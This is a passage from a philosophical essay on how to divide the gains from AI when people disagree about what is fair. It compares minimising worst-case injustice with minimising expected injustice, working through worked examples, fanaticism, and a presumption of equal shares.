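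Giving everyone with a complaint a veto works only for rights against interference, Nagel explains, because everybody can respect those at the same time. There cannot be a right to life or to medical care in this strict sense, since sometimes every available action leads to someone's death. Similarly, highest due shares that add up to 163⅓ cannot all be met from 100, so every division leaves somebody with a possible complaint. The remaining option is to compare complaints one against one and choose the division whose strongest complaint is as weak as possible. Nagel thinks pairwise comparison is the natural way to settle conflicting claims, because concern for others means looking at the world from each person's point of view in turn, rather than from one viewpoint that contains them all.

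A divider who does this can give Ada, Ben and Chloe the same reason for the division. Any division that made one person's largest possible shortfall smaller than 21.1 would have made at least one other person's larger than 21.1.

I think the argument is strong when people actually have the complaints being compared, but much weaker when they only might have them. Chloe has a complaint about her 38.9 units only if the need view, or something like it, is right. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, describes moral justification as "interactive", meaning that whether one person may reject a principle depends on the reasons that people in other positions have for wanting it. Those reasons are all real and exist together. The worst-injustice rule instead compares Ada's reasons under one moral view with Chloe's under another, when at most one of these views is correct. Its defender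 can reply that if the contribution view is right, Ada has been fully wronged, and telling her that the view looked unlikely does not give her what she was owed. That is true, but one could say the same of anyone's complaint under any view, however far-fetched.

Scanlon and Nagel also do not measure a person's complaint by the gap between what they get and what they are due under a theory of justice. Nagel's egalitarian gives priority to the worst-off rather than the most wronged.

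### Ben's twenty units

Every row of the table gives Ben at least 20 units, but the worst-injustice rule gives him 12.2. The divider therefore knows in advance that Ben will get at least 7.8 units less than justice requires, whatever it turns out to require.

An even worse result is that someone can get nothing when everyone agrees on what they are due. Suppose Ben is due exactly 20, and the only dispute is whether the other 80 units belong to Ada or to Chloe. The highest due shares for Ada, Ben and Chloe are then 80, 20 and 80, the common loss is 30, and the division is 50/0/50. Giving Ben his 20 units would leave 40 each for Ada and Chloe, and whichever of them is due the 80 would be 40 units short instead of 30.

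Thomson lists a "reasonable lower bound" that some economists impose on bankruptcy rules. Each of n claimants should get at least 1/n of their claim or 1/n of the estate, whichever is smaller. Constrained equal losses violates this bound, which is 6⅔ units for Ben here. Using relative shortfalls helps him, but not enough. He gets 20.4 units in the original example, just above his minimum, but only 11.1 of his undisputed 20 in this one.

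The obvious fix is to give everyone their lowest due share first. Thomson describes a similar idea for someone who has narrowed the choice to a family of rules but not to a single rule. Each claimant is certain to be entitled to at least the smallest amount that any rule in the family would award, so the divider should award that amount first and then divide the rest. When the candidate distributions have the same total, there is always enough to cover these minimums, because each distribution already gives everyone at least their minimum. In the original example, this approach gives 45/20/35 and raises the worst possible shortfall from 21.1 to 25.

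*Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) studies rules that give everyone a fixed minimum, or their whole claim if that is smaller, and divide the rest in proportion to the unmet part of each claim. With a minimum of 20 each, Ada would get 39.4, Ben 25.2 and Chloe 35.5. These shares are very close to the 40/25/35 compromise, and Ada could be 30.6 units short.

Someone who accepts the complaint argument may resist even the first repair, since it gives Ada and Chloe possible complaints of 25 in order to reduce one of 21.1. But Ben, unlike them, can complain that the divider was certain to wrong him. That difference doesn't count under the worst-injustice rule, which treats a shortfall on every view like a shortfall on only one.

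### A founder who might be due half

The rule gives extreme results when there are many people and one of them might be due a great deal. Suppose AI yields gains of $80 trillion a year for eight billion people, or $10,000 each if shared equally. On one view, perhaps about the value of a decisive invention, the founder of an AI company is due half of the gains. Nobody else is due more than $20,000 on any view.

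The highest due shares are $40 trillion for the founder and $20,000 for each of the others, or about $200 trillion in all. This is $120 trillion more than there is to share. If the shortfall is split equally among eight billion people, each person must get $15,000 less than their highest due share. The founder therefore gets $40 trillion minus $15,000, and everyone else gets $5,000.

If the divider had never considered the founder's view and had treated the founder like everybody else, each person would have received $10,000. Considering that one view halves the income of nearly everyone on Earth. The calculation doesn't use the view's probability, so the result is the same whether the view is probably right or has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

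This problem remains even if the divider weights each person's complaint by its probability and then minimises the largest weighted complaint. Suppose the founder's view has one chance in a million of being right. The division above keeps every complaint at or below $15,000, so the best division under the weighted rule must keep every weighted complaint within that limit too. The founder's unweighted shortfall can then be at most a million times $15,000, or $15 billion, which leaves the founder with more than $39.98 trillion. As long as the divider considers people one at a time, a small probability of a shortfall of trillions outweighs any complaint an ordinary person could have.

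Measuring shortfalls relative to what each person was due makes more difference. The founder's share falls to a fifth of the gains, or $16 trillion, and everyone else gets $8,000. Each person could then be 60% short of what they were due. This is better, but $16 trillion is still a strange amount to pay out because of a view that may be almost certainly false.

Measuring injustice in wellbeing is the more promising reply. Nagel notes that for many goods a further amount is worth less to someone who already has plenty. How much this helps depends on how quickly the value falls. Suppose that people have no other income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, losses depend only on ratios, so the result is the same as with relative shortfalls and the founder still gets $16 trillion. If the value of extra income falls faster, so that going from $10,000 to $20,000 is worth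 at least as much as going from $20,000 to any larger sum, the founder gets about $20,000 and everyone else about $10,000. (Minus one divided by income has this property.) The founder's income therefore depends heavily on an assumption about the wellbeing of the extremely rich that is very hard to test.

A believer in contribution will reject the change of measure anyway, since on that view the founder's wealth makes the wrong no smaller.

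### Many slightly smaller injustices

Giving everybody else another $1,000 would cost $8 trillion, a fifth of the founder's income. The rule forbids this because the founder's possible shortfall would rise from $15,000 to $8 trillion. Under the rule, it doesn't matter that almost eight billion other people's possible shortfalls would each fall by $1,000.

In *Justifiability to each person*, Derek Parfit (2003) objects to this feature of Scanlon's theory, which he calls the "Individualist Restriction". It allows a person to reject a principle only because of what it means for a single individual. Parfit argues that the restriction can require giving people equal chances of rescue when this saves fewer lives, and that it handles distributive justice badly when some people start out better off than others. The second problem is acute in the founder case. By contrast, *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity*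 (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) concludes that some forms of contractualism, the family of theories that includes Scanlon's, can safely ignore demands to add up complaints.

When the total is fixed and divisible, leximin selects the same division as the rule, so a defender can't use it to give smaller injustices some weight. Leximin minimises the largest shortfall first, then the second largest among the divisions that tie, and so on, but the rule's solution is unique, which leaves no ties to break. Arin and Benito-Ostolaza note in *The Lexmax Rule for Bankruptcy Problems* that constrained equal losses is already the leximin choice over losses.

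Leximin does help when one person's shortfall cannot be reduced below a certain level. Suppose that only 20 units can reach Chloe, because the rest would have to come through a service that her village cannot get. She may be 40 units short whatever the divider does, so the plain rule permits 80/0/20, in which Ben is at most 33⅓ short. Leximin goes on to compare Ada with Ben and picks 58.3/21.7/20. Van Parijs, in *Unjust inequalities. Is maximin the answer?*, discusses similar ties in the distribution of freedom and thinks they mostly disappear once we consider a realistic range of policies. But leximin never accepts a larger worst shortfall to reduce smaller ones, however many there are, so it leaves the founder's $40 trillion unchanged.

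Limited aggregation goes further by letting smaller complaints add up against a larger one, but only if each is big enough by comparison. The viewers' annoyance is too trivial to count against Jones's pain, while several people who are each 20 units short could together outweigh one who is 21 short. This fits most people's judgements about such cases better than either pure view. In the founder case, though, it backfires if complaints are measured in money. A shortfall of $15,000 is trivial next to a possible shortfall of $40 trillion, so the complaints of eight billion people would not count. Limited aggregation can therefore help only if it measures complaints in wellbeing or something like it.

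Dividing up the benefits at stake shows another difference between Jones and the founder. In *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, Stefánsson discusses a mine in which one miner is trapped and sure to die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead raise the survival chances of 100 other miners from 98% to 98.98% each. Stefánsson would rescue the trapped miner. He assumes that if each part of a large benefit would be better given to one person than any of the small benefits would be to the others, that person should get the whole. A percentage point of survival matters more for someone who is about to die, so the assumption favours the trapped miner. The founder's $40 trillion can be divided into eight billion parts of $5,000. Hardly anyone would think each part better spent on the founder than on an ordinary person, unless they already believed that the founder was owed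 it. The founder's complaint is enormous only as a sum, so it lacks what made Jones's complaint compelling.

### Which views to admit

A defender can also leave the founder's view out of the table. Because the rule doesn't weight views by their probability, the result depends heavily on which views are included.

Rabinowicz takes the worst case over every candidate with a probability above zero, which is a clear test but excludes almost nothing. Suppose a follower of Nozick persuades the divider to add a row in which Ada is due all 100 units. Her highest due share rises by 30, and the division changes from 48.9/12.2/38.9 to 68.9/2.2/28.9. Ada gains 20 units, two thirds of the increase in her claim. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) proves that with three or more claimants, constrained equal losses can give a claimant up to 1 − 1/N of each unit she adds by exaggerating her claim,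 where N is the number of claimants. With eight billion claimants, that is almost the whole unit. If the divider admitted just one view on which the founder was due everything, the founder would get everything except about $20,000, which the rest of the world would share. Anyone with a lot at stake would have good reason to pay philosophers to defend such a view.

So there has to be some test of reasonableness, and philosophers disagree about how strict it should be. Scanlon contrasts his position with that of Gerald Gaus, who held that moral rules must be justifiable to each person by that person's own standards, provided others can find these standards intelligible. Someone who thinks that certain people do not deserve help can then block a duty to help them. Scanlon asks what has become of respect for the people whose need is dismissed. A divider who follows Gaus would admit very many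 views. If, for each person, some intelligible view held that this person was due everything, all the highest due shares would be the same and the rule would recommend equal shares. A divider who follows Scanlon would admit fewer views, but would have to judge which ones are reasonable, which is much of what people disagreed about in the first place.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer a possible minimum standard. They quote Broome's remark that even "weaker claims require some satisfaction", and their Central Claim would exclude any distribution that leaves someone with nothing. This rules out the row in which Ada takes all 100 units, but not the founder's view, which leaves $40 trillion for everyone else, or about $5,000 each.

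Räikkä (2019), in *Distribution and ignorance*, asks how much an allocator needs to know before treating people differently, if the default is to treat them equally. The divider could similarly require a minimum amount of evidence before admitting a view that favours the founder, such as a probability of 1%. This brings back the probabilities that the rule was meant to avoid, and the outcome then depends on how the divider counts views. A 3% chance that the founder is due about half meets the threshold if the divider counts it as one view, but not if the divider splits it evenly into five views that name slightly different fractions. A small change in probability can also have a very large effect. If the probability rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, the divider admits the founder's view instead of leaving it out, and the founder's share jumps from $10,000, the same as everyone else's, to $40 trillion.

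## Minimising expected injustice

The worst-injustice rule gives the founder $40 trillion because it ignores how likely it is that the founder is owed the money. The expected-injustice rule takes that likelihood into account. Let pₖ be the probability that candidate distribution k is the fair one, and let d(x, yᵏ) be the injustice of division x if it is. The rule is to choose the shares that

minimise Σₖ pₖ d(x, yᵏ), with every xᵢ at least zero and Σ xᵢ = T.

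Rabinowicz calls this sum the expected unfairness of a division. The probabilities, which add up to one, are the divider's degrees of confidence in the candidates. The formula does not specify the injustice measure d, and changing d can alter the answer as much as changing the probabilities.

### Averages and medians

Suppose injustice is the sum of the squared differences between what people get and what they are due. The best share for each person is then the average of their due shares, weighted by probability. If contribution, need and equality are equally likely, Ada gets (70 + 10 + 33⅓)/3, or 37.8 units, Ben gets 27.8 and Chloe gets 34.4. These averages add up to 100 because every row of the table does.

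The divider could reach the same division by splitting the 100 units into three equal funds and asking a believer in each view to divide one of them fairly. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* similarly divides a donor's resources between moral theories that disagree about which charity she should support. The result can change if the three believers anticipate one another. The believer in contribution might give a whole fund to Ada, and the believer in need might give one to Chloe. The egalitarian would then give the third to Ben, whom the others had left out, so that everyone ends up with 33⅓.

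If injustice is instead the sum of the shortfalls, every missing unit counts equally, so the divider should first hand out the units most likely to be due. Ada's first 10 units are due on every view, her next 23⅓ on two views, and her remaining 36⅔ only on the contribution view.

| | Due on all three views | Due on two | Due on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 23⅓ | 36⅔ |
| Ben | 20 | 10 | 3⅓ |
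| Chloe | 10 | 23⅓ | 26⅔ |
| Total | 40 | 56⅔ | 66⅔ |

The first two columns use up 96⅔ units and give each person their median due share, which is 33⅓ for Ada, 30 for Ben and 33⅓ for Chloe. The last 3⅓ units can go to anyone who might be due them. If Ben gets them, all three have equal shares, so an equal split is among the best divisions under this measure.

| Division | Average total shortfall | Average squared difference | Largest possible shortfall |
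|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 21.1 | 1,111 | 36.7 |
| Average of the views: 37.8/27.8/34.4 | 21.9 | 1,059 | 32.2 |
| Worst-injustice rule: 48.9/12.2/38.9 | 29.6 | 1,444 | 21.1 |

(The figure of 21.1 appears twice by coincidence.)

Ben does much better than under the worst-injustice rule, because either measure gives him at least the 20 units that every view gives him. Minimising summed shortfalls first allocates the units that everyone agrees on. The other measure gives him the average of what the views give him, which can't be lower than the lowest of those amounts.

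### From 0.49 to 0.51

New evidence affects the best division very differently under the two measures. Suppose the contribution view has a probability of 0.49, and the need and equality views split the rest equally. When shortfalls are summed, the best division is 36.7/30/33.3. If the probability of the contribution view rises to 0.51, the best division becomes 70/20/10.

The jump happens because 33⅓ units move from Ben and Chloe to Ada all at once. At 0.49, Ada's units above 33⅓ are slightly less likely to be due than Ben's units between 20 and 30 and Chloe's between 10 and 33⅓. At 0.51, Ada's are slightly more likely to be due, so she gets all 33⅓. With squared differences, her share rises only from 45.4 to 46.3.

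The same thing happens under any measure that satisfies Rabinowicz's symmetry condition and triangle inequality. Suppose one view has a probability above a half, and the divider moves away from the division that view favours. The move increases the injustice by the full distance if the view is right, and reduces it by at most that distance if the view is wrong. Since the view is more likely to be right than wrong, any move increases the expected injustice. So the divider should not move, and the other views have no influence on the result.

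A defender of summed shortfalls can point out that a mistake near the threshold adds little to the expected total shortfall. If the probability is really 0.51 and the divider chooses 36.7/30/33.3, that shortfall is 24.4 instead of 23.7. This will not reassure Chloe, who loses 23⅓ units when the divider becomes slightly more confident in a view that she may reject.

### The case for averaging over moral views

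Unlike the worst-injustice rule, the expected-injustice rule can use every due share in the table and every probability. A divider who finds good reasons to doubt the contribution view can therefore act on them without ruling the view out.

The expected-injustice rule also avoids a sudden change in what is required when a view's probability rises just above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists continuity among the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Continuity means that an option that is wrong to choose remains wrong when the probabilities change very slightly. The worst-injustice rule violates continuity, because paying the founder $40 trillion goes from wrong to required as soon as the founder's view has any chance of being right. Under the expected-injustice rule, a very small change in the probabilities can change the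 best division only if another division was already almost as good.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the most general argument for averaging. An option's "choiceworthiness" is the strength of the reasons to choose it, and the book argues that people unsure about morality should maximise expected choiceworthiness, at least when they can compare it across moral theories. If reducing a division's injustice makes it more choiceworthy to the same degree, minimising expected injustice applies this rule to sharing the gains.

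MacAskill and colleagues argue by analogy with uncertainty about facts. The standard theory weights each possible outcome by its probability, whether the uncertainty concerns biology or the weather, and they think an exception for morality would be arbitrary. In their example, Sophie is sure that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be worth a lot of effort to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre.

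The analogy suits the sharing of AI gains well, because factual and moral doubts about what Ben contributed are just as hard to separate.

In an ordinary gamble, it is often sensible to choose an option that is sure not to be the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a well-known case in which a doctor, Jill, can treat a minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A. Similarly, 40/25/35 may be the right choice even though it is unjust under every view in the table.

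Not every measure of injustice supports this kind of compromise. Suppose only contribution and need are possible, with equal probability. The expected total shortfall is then 30 units for 70/20/10, 10/30/60 and 40/25/35, so the divider has no reason to prefer the compromise. With squared differences, the compromise has an average injustice of 1,550, compared with 3,100 for either extreme. Drug A is clearly best because it is almost as good as a cure, whereas 40/25/35 is exactly halfway between the two extremes. Anyone who thinks the divider should still compromise must believe either that injustice grows faster than the shortfall or that people should be averse to moral risk. MacAskill and colleagues are open to the second option, provided that the same aversion is correct for factual risks.

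Under the expected-injustice rule, an improbable view can still count for a lot if the possible injustice is large enough. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Saving a child's life cost about $3,200 when they wrote. They suggest that someone who gives Singer's conclusion a probability of at least 10% should donate, while someone who gives it less than 1% may perhaps keep the money.

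### Whether moral views can have probabilities

Many philosophers would say that if the need view is correct, it is necessarily correct. Its chance of being right is then either zero or one, so a probability of one third seems to make no sense.

MacAskill and colleagues reply with an example from mathematics. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is. The probability measures that person's confidence, and people can be unsure of necessary truths. MacAskill and colleagues admit that standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of one, so a full account would have to depart from it.

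The reply shows that confidence in a moral view can come in degrees, but not how to choose the numbers. We can give each possible value of an unknown digit of π a probability of one tenth because there are ten digits and, as far as anyone can tell, each appears equally often. Nobody has a similar reason for giving contribution, need and equality a third each, and the evidence may not support any precise number.

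Some philosophers accept that people have degrees of confidence in moral views but deny that this confidence affects what they ought to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Brian Weatherson argues that someone guided by their confidence in moral views cares about doing the right thing, whatever it is, when they should care about what makes it right, such as Chloe's hunger. Elizabeth Harman argues that if duties depended on moral beliefs, moral ignorance would be an excuse, and she thinks it isn't. On their view, the divider should follow the correct row, however confident they are in it.

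This advice is hard to apply because the divider has to choose without knowing which row is correct. Weatherson's objection seems weaker for a public body than for a private person, since citizens have more reason to care about how a government divides the gains than about its motives. Harman's objection is harder to dismiss. A divider who was sincerely certain that the founder was owed everything would minimise expected injustice by giving the founder everything, and few people would think this certainty a good excuse. The rule therefore needs probabilities that are reasonable to hold, not just whatever the divider believes.

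### Whose probabilities a public decision should use

A government that divides the gains from AI acts for people who disagree about what is fair. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, describe three ways to choose the probabilities for such a decision but leave open which is best.

One option is to address each citizen separately, using that citizen's own probabilities, but then the answer differs between citizens. If shortfalls are summed, a citizen who is 60% confident that shares should follow contribution should favour 70/20/10, while another who is 60% confident that they should follow need should favour 10/30/60.

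Another is to use only probabilities that someone could rationally hold. This excludes great confidence in a deeply racist view, for example, but Barrett and Schmidt allow a wide range of rational opinions about libertarianism and its rivals. Both neighbours' opinions could fall within that range.

The third way treats society as a single agent and builds its probabilities from its members' beliefs. Someone must then decide whose beliefs to include. If most people in the country where Ada's company is based favoured contribution and most people in the world favoured need, the choice of population would decide who got most of the money. Also, when people stand to gain from a belief, its popularity is a poor guide to how likely it is to be true.

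Many political philosophers think a government should not rely on anyone's favourite moral theory. According to the public justification principle, it may enforce only laws that it can justify to every reasonable person. Barrett and Schmidt conclude that a government that maximised expected choiceworthiness would usually have good reason to follow this principle. When a reasonable person objects to a law, there is a fair chance that the objection is right. Defenders of public justification may also be right that it is disrespectful to impose laws on people who reasonably reject them. Finally, many moral theories treat coercion as bad in itself, while no plausible theory treats a failure to coerce that way.

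The point about coercion doesn't clearly favour leaving the gains with their present owners. Redistribution requires taxes, but the state also uses force to keep other people from taking or using what Ada owns. It isn't obvious that protecting her 70 units involves less coercion than taxing 30 of them.

The case for public justification is strongest when the standard is low and a law passes if everyone can live with it. Barrett and Schmidt imagine two reasonable people who each have about an even chance of being right. Both find one law acceptable, but two other laws would each be great according to one person and disastrous according to the other. The acceptable law passes the low standard and probably also maximises expected choiceworthiness.

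In the example, such a standard might be that nobody is more than 30 units short on any view. The divider would then minimise expected injustice within this limit. With summed shortfalls and equal probabilities, one of the best divisions is 40/30/30, and the expected total shortfall rises only from 21.1 to 22.2. The limit also makes the result less sensitive to the probabilities. When the probability of the contribution view rises from 0.49 to 0.51, Ada's share rises from 40 to 50 with the limit and from 36.7 to 70 without it. The choice of 30 is arbitrary, so people who want a larger share would probably argue about the limit too.

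Barrett and Schmidt treat public justification as a weighty consideration that a government can override when enough is at stake. It counts for more when more people object or when their objections are stronger. For example, some reasonable people deny that a state owes anything to people in other countries. If they are wrong, ignoring people abroad could be a disaster, because there are so many of them. A government that thinks the objectors are reasonably likely to be wrong should sometimes act despite their objections. On this view, a rich country might have to share AI gains abroad even if many of its citizens reasonably disagreed.

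### One large injustice against many small ones

Suppose a million dollars could pay for one patient's treatment or give a million other people a dollar each. The view that the patient is due the whole sum has a probability of 0.49, and the view that the others are due a dollar each and the patient nothing has a probability of 0.51. If injustice is measured by adding up everyone's shortfalls, the expected injustice is $510,000 if the patient gets the money and $490,000 if the others do. Minimising expected injustice therefore means giving the patient nothing, although nobody else could be wronged by more than a dollar. Anyone who thinks a division must be justifiable to each person will object.

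A defender might reply that people accept small risks of disaster for small benefits all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of cycling to a shop instead of walking, which saves half an hour but slightly raises the risk of a fatal accident. Some contractualists think that a rule letting people impose such risks on one another is acceptable if each person would accept it in advance. The patient's case is different because one person bears the risk and another gets the benefit. If the first view is right, the patient loses a million dollars' worth of treatment and gets nothing in exchange.

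A better reply is to keep averaging over moral views but use a measure of injustice that gives more weight to large shortfalls. If injustice is the sum of the squared shortfalls, the patient gets all but about a dollar of the million.

But the same measure brings back the problem of the founder. Suppose that either the founder is due $40 trillion and everyone else about $5,000, or everyone is due $10,000.

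| Injustice measure | Founder's income if the founder's view has a probability of one in a million | Founder's income if the probability is one in 10,000 | Patient's share of the million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of shortfalls | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Sum of squared differences | about $40 million | about $4 billion | $490,000 |
| Euclidean, shortfalls only | $10,000 | $40 trillion | $1 million |
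| Sum of squared shortfalls | almost $40 trillion | almost $40 trillion | almost $1 million |

Squaring makes the founder's possible shortfall far outweigh everyone else's combined. If the founder gets $40 trillion and equality is right, eight billion people are each $5,000 short. If everyone gets $10,000 and the founder's view is right, the founder is about $40 trillion short. The square of that shortfall is eight billion times the sum of the squares of the $5,000 shortfalls. Even if the founder's view had only one chance in eight billion of being right, minimising expected injustice would give the founder about $20 trillion.

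Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, explains that maximising expected choiceworthiness inherits this problem from expected value theory, in which very improbable possibilities with very high stakes can dominate a decision. Summing shortfalls avoids fanaticism as long as a missing unit counts the same on every view. The total shortfall can't exceed the amount there is to share, so a view with a one-in-a-million chance of being correct can add at most a millionth of that amount to the expected injustice.

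Heavier weights on large shortfalls also bring back the problem of Ben's undisputed 20 units. With squared shortfalls and equal probabilities, the best division is 45.2/19.5/35.2, which gives Ben slightly less than he is due on any view. As the power rises above two, the division approaches the worst-injustice rule's 48.9/12.2/38.9, whatever the probabilities are, as long as none is zero. The worst-injustice rule is in this sense an extreme case of the expected-injustice rule, with so much weight on the largest shortfall that the probabilities no longer matter.

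Squaring the differences avoids both extremes, because it also counts the founder's huge surplus if equality is right. But the patient would then get $490,000, which is useless if the treatment costs a million and can't be divided. Measuring losses in wellbeing would distinguish the patient, who may die, from the founder, who would lose very little by having $10 billion instead of $40 trillion. A divider could then give large losses extra weight without giving the founder most of the money.

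## When both rules recommend equal shares

Ada gets 48.9 units under the worst-injustice rule and 37.8 if the divider averages the three views. In both cases, the divider knows that Ada built the system, that Ben's work trained it and that Chloe is poor. Given only a list of three names, most people would split the 100 units equally. Philosophers call this default the presumption of equality, the principle that people should be treated equally unless the available information distinguishes them. Rabinowicz defends it by showing that when nothing distinguishes people, equal shares usually minimise both the expected injustice and the worst possible injustice.

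### Symmetric ignorance

The defence assumes symmetric ignorance, meaning that swapping any two people leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the divider thinks 70/20/10 has a 5% chance of being fair, they must also give a 5% chance to 20/70/10 and to each of the four other ways of assigning these amounts to the three people. Rabinowicz calls a complete set of such rearrangements a structure. The structure of 70/20/10 has six members, that of 100/0/0 has three, and that of the equal split has one.

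Under symmetric ignorance, the divider may be certain that one of the three people is due everything, as long as each is equally likely to be that person. Equal shares are then certain to be unjust. Rabinowicz still recommends them because the equal split is at the centre of the space of divisions, and the fair division is no more likely to lie in one direction than in another. Staying at the centre should therefore keep the expected distance from the fair division small.

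### The two theorems

Whether this geometric idea works depends on the injustice measure. Rabinowicz's Structure Condition requires that, for every structure, the average distance to its members is no greater from the equal split than from any other division. He proves that equal shares minimise expected injustice in every state of symmetric ignorance if and only if the measure meets this condition.

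Under symmetric ignorance, all members of a structure are equally probable, so a division's expected injustice is a weighted average of its average distances to the structures, with the same weights for every division. If no division has a smaller average distance to any structure than the equal split, none can have a smaller weighted average, so the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary. If another division were closer on average than the equal split to the members of one structure, a divider who was sure that the fair division belonged to that structure, but had no idea which member it was, should choose that other division.

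The Minimax Condition uses largest distances where the Structure Condition uses average distances. Equal shares minimise the worst possible injustice in every state of symmetric ignorance if and only if the measure meets the Minimax Condition. Every impartial measure that meets the Structure Condition also meets the Minimax Condition. Reshuffling people doesn't change the equal division, so an impartial measure puts it at the same distance from every member of a structure. Its largest distance to the structure therefore equals its average distance. By the Structure Condition, no other division has a smaller average distance. A division's largest distance can't be smaller than its average, so no other division has a smaller largest distance either.

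Both conditions hold for every Minkowski distance, including the sum of the differences and Euclidean distance. They also hold for a standard measure of distance between rankings, which matters if the divider has to decide who gets access to a scarce system first.

The worst-injustice rule reaches equal shares more directly. Under symmetric ignorance, everyone has the same highest due share, so subtracting the same loss from each leaves everyone with the same amount. This doesn't depend on the probabilities, so the rule recommends equal shares whenever the highest due shares are equal. Rabinowicz's minimax concerns the injustice of the whole division, not one person's shortfall.

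### A short proof for divisible goods

Rabinowicz says that finding simpler conditions that would guarantee the Structure Condition is a major outstanding problem. For goods that can be divided as finely as we like, impartiality and convexity are enough. A measure is convex if an average of several divisions is never more unjust than those divisions are on average. For one person's shortfall, this means each further missing unit is at least as bad as the one before.

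Take any division a among n people, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be its n! reshufflings. Each person gets each of the amounts equally often, so the average of all the reshufflings is the equal split e. With 70/20/10, for example, each person gets 70 twice, 20 twice and 10 twice, which averages 33⅓. If b is the fair division, convexity therefore gives

d(e, b) ≤ (1/n!) Σⱼ d(aⱼ, b).

Next, all the reshufflings have the same expected injustice. If the measure is impartial, swapping Ada and Ben in the chosen division has the same effect as swapping them in every candidate distribution, and under symmetric ignorance the second swap changes no probabilities. Averaging the inequality over the candidates then shows that the expected injustice of e is at most that of a.

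The worst case works in the same way. Every reshuffling has the same worst possible injustice as a, so none of the terms on the right exceeds it, and neither does their average, whichever b is fair. The worst possible injustice of e is therefore no greater than that of a.

Convexity is a weak requirement. The sum of the shortfalls, the sum of their squares and the largest shortfall are all convex, as are measures that count surpluses and shortfalls relative to what people are due. Losses of wellbeing are also convex if extra income is worth less to people who have more and everyone benefits from income in the same way. The choice among these measures considerably changed the best division for Ada, Ben and Chloe, but under symmetric ignorance equal shares are among the best divisions on all of them.

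Economists have a similar pair of results about welfare. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, traces them to Abba Lerner, who asked in the 1940s how to divide a fixed income without knowing who would benefit most from it. Suppose one of two people gets √y units of welfare from an income of y, and the other gets 2√y. Giving 80 of 100 units of income to the person who benefits more would maximise total welfare, at 22.4. If we guessed wrong about who that was, the total would be 17.9. Guessing yields 20.1 on average, while equal shares are certain to yield 21.2. By Lerner's theorem, equal shares maximise expected welfare if extra income is worth less the more a person has and every matching of people to benefits is equally likely. Amartya Sen generalised the theorem and proved that equal shares also maximise the lowest possible welfare.

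Critics objected to the assumption of equal probabilities. Stewart reports that the economist Ian Little wrote that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow". A person who has no idea who is due what need not believe that all the reshufflings are equally likely. Sen's worst-case theorem avoids this objection because it assumes only that each person might be any of the types. Rabinowicz's assumes only a symmetric list of possible fair divisions.

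### When one of three people is due everything

Suppose one of three people is due all the gains and each is equally likely to be that person. We count the total gains as 1 and compare the equal split with giving everything to one person.

| Injustice measure | Equal split, expected | Equal split, worst | All to one, expected | All to one, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of deviations | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
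| Euclidean distance | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| Sum of squared deviations | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

With equal shares, the person who is due everything gets 2/3 too little and the other two each get 1/3 too much, so the deviations add up to 4/3 whoever that person is. Giving everything to one person is right a third of the time. Otherwise, one person gets 1 too little and another gets 1 too much, so the deviations add up to 2. The average total is therefore 4/3, the same as with equal shares, but the worst case is higher.

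All divisions tie on expected total shortfall. Whoever receives any part of the gains has a one-in-three chance of being the person due it, so the expected total shortfall is always 2/3. The rule of minimising expected total shortfall therefore permits giving everything to the first person on the list. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that no division has a lower expected total shortfall than equal shares.

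The worst-injustice rule breaks the tie in favour of equal shares. Under equal shares, no one can be more than 2/3 short. Any other division gives at least one person less than 1/3, and that person might be due everything, which would leave them more than 2/3 short. Giving extra weight to large deviations also breaks the tie, as the other rows of the table show. So the presumption of equality is stronger under the worst-injustice rule than under the expected-injustice rule with summed shortfalls, although neither rule ever conflicts with it here.

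### When the two rules disagree

The rules can disagree even under symmetric ignorance if the measure isn't convex. Suppose that one of two people is due everything, each is equally likely to be that person, and injustice is the sum of the square roots of the deviations. Equal shares give one person half too little and the other half too much, so the injustice is 2 × √½, or about 1.41, in either case. Giving everything to one person results in an injustice of 0 or 2, which averages 1. The expected-injustice rule therefore recommends giving everything to one of them and ranks equal shares last of all divisions, while minimising the worst case recommends equal shares.

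This measure meets all five of Rabinowicz's conditions, including symmetry, the triangle inequality and impartiality. For two people, it also meets the Minimax Condition but not the Structure Condition. Rabinowicz wondered whether such a measure existed and wrote that he knew of no plausible one.

The measure's plausibility depends on whether someone who gets a quarter less than they are due can have suffered half as great an injustice as someone who gets nothing. A believer in strict property rights might accept something like this, because they think taking anything from its owner is a serious wrong and taking more adds less to it. The measure also suits goods that are of little use in part. If half a course of treatment brings only 30% of the benefit, a patient who needed the full course and got half has still lost 70% of the benefit. Giving half a course to each of two people when only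 one is ill would then be a poor choice, at least if the aim is to minimise expected injustice. Cash is different because the first units usually matter most to people who have little, so someone who is due a large sum and gets half of it has usually avoided more than half of the loss.

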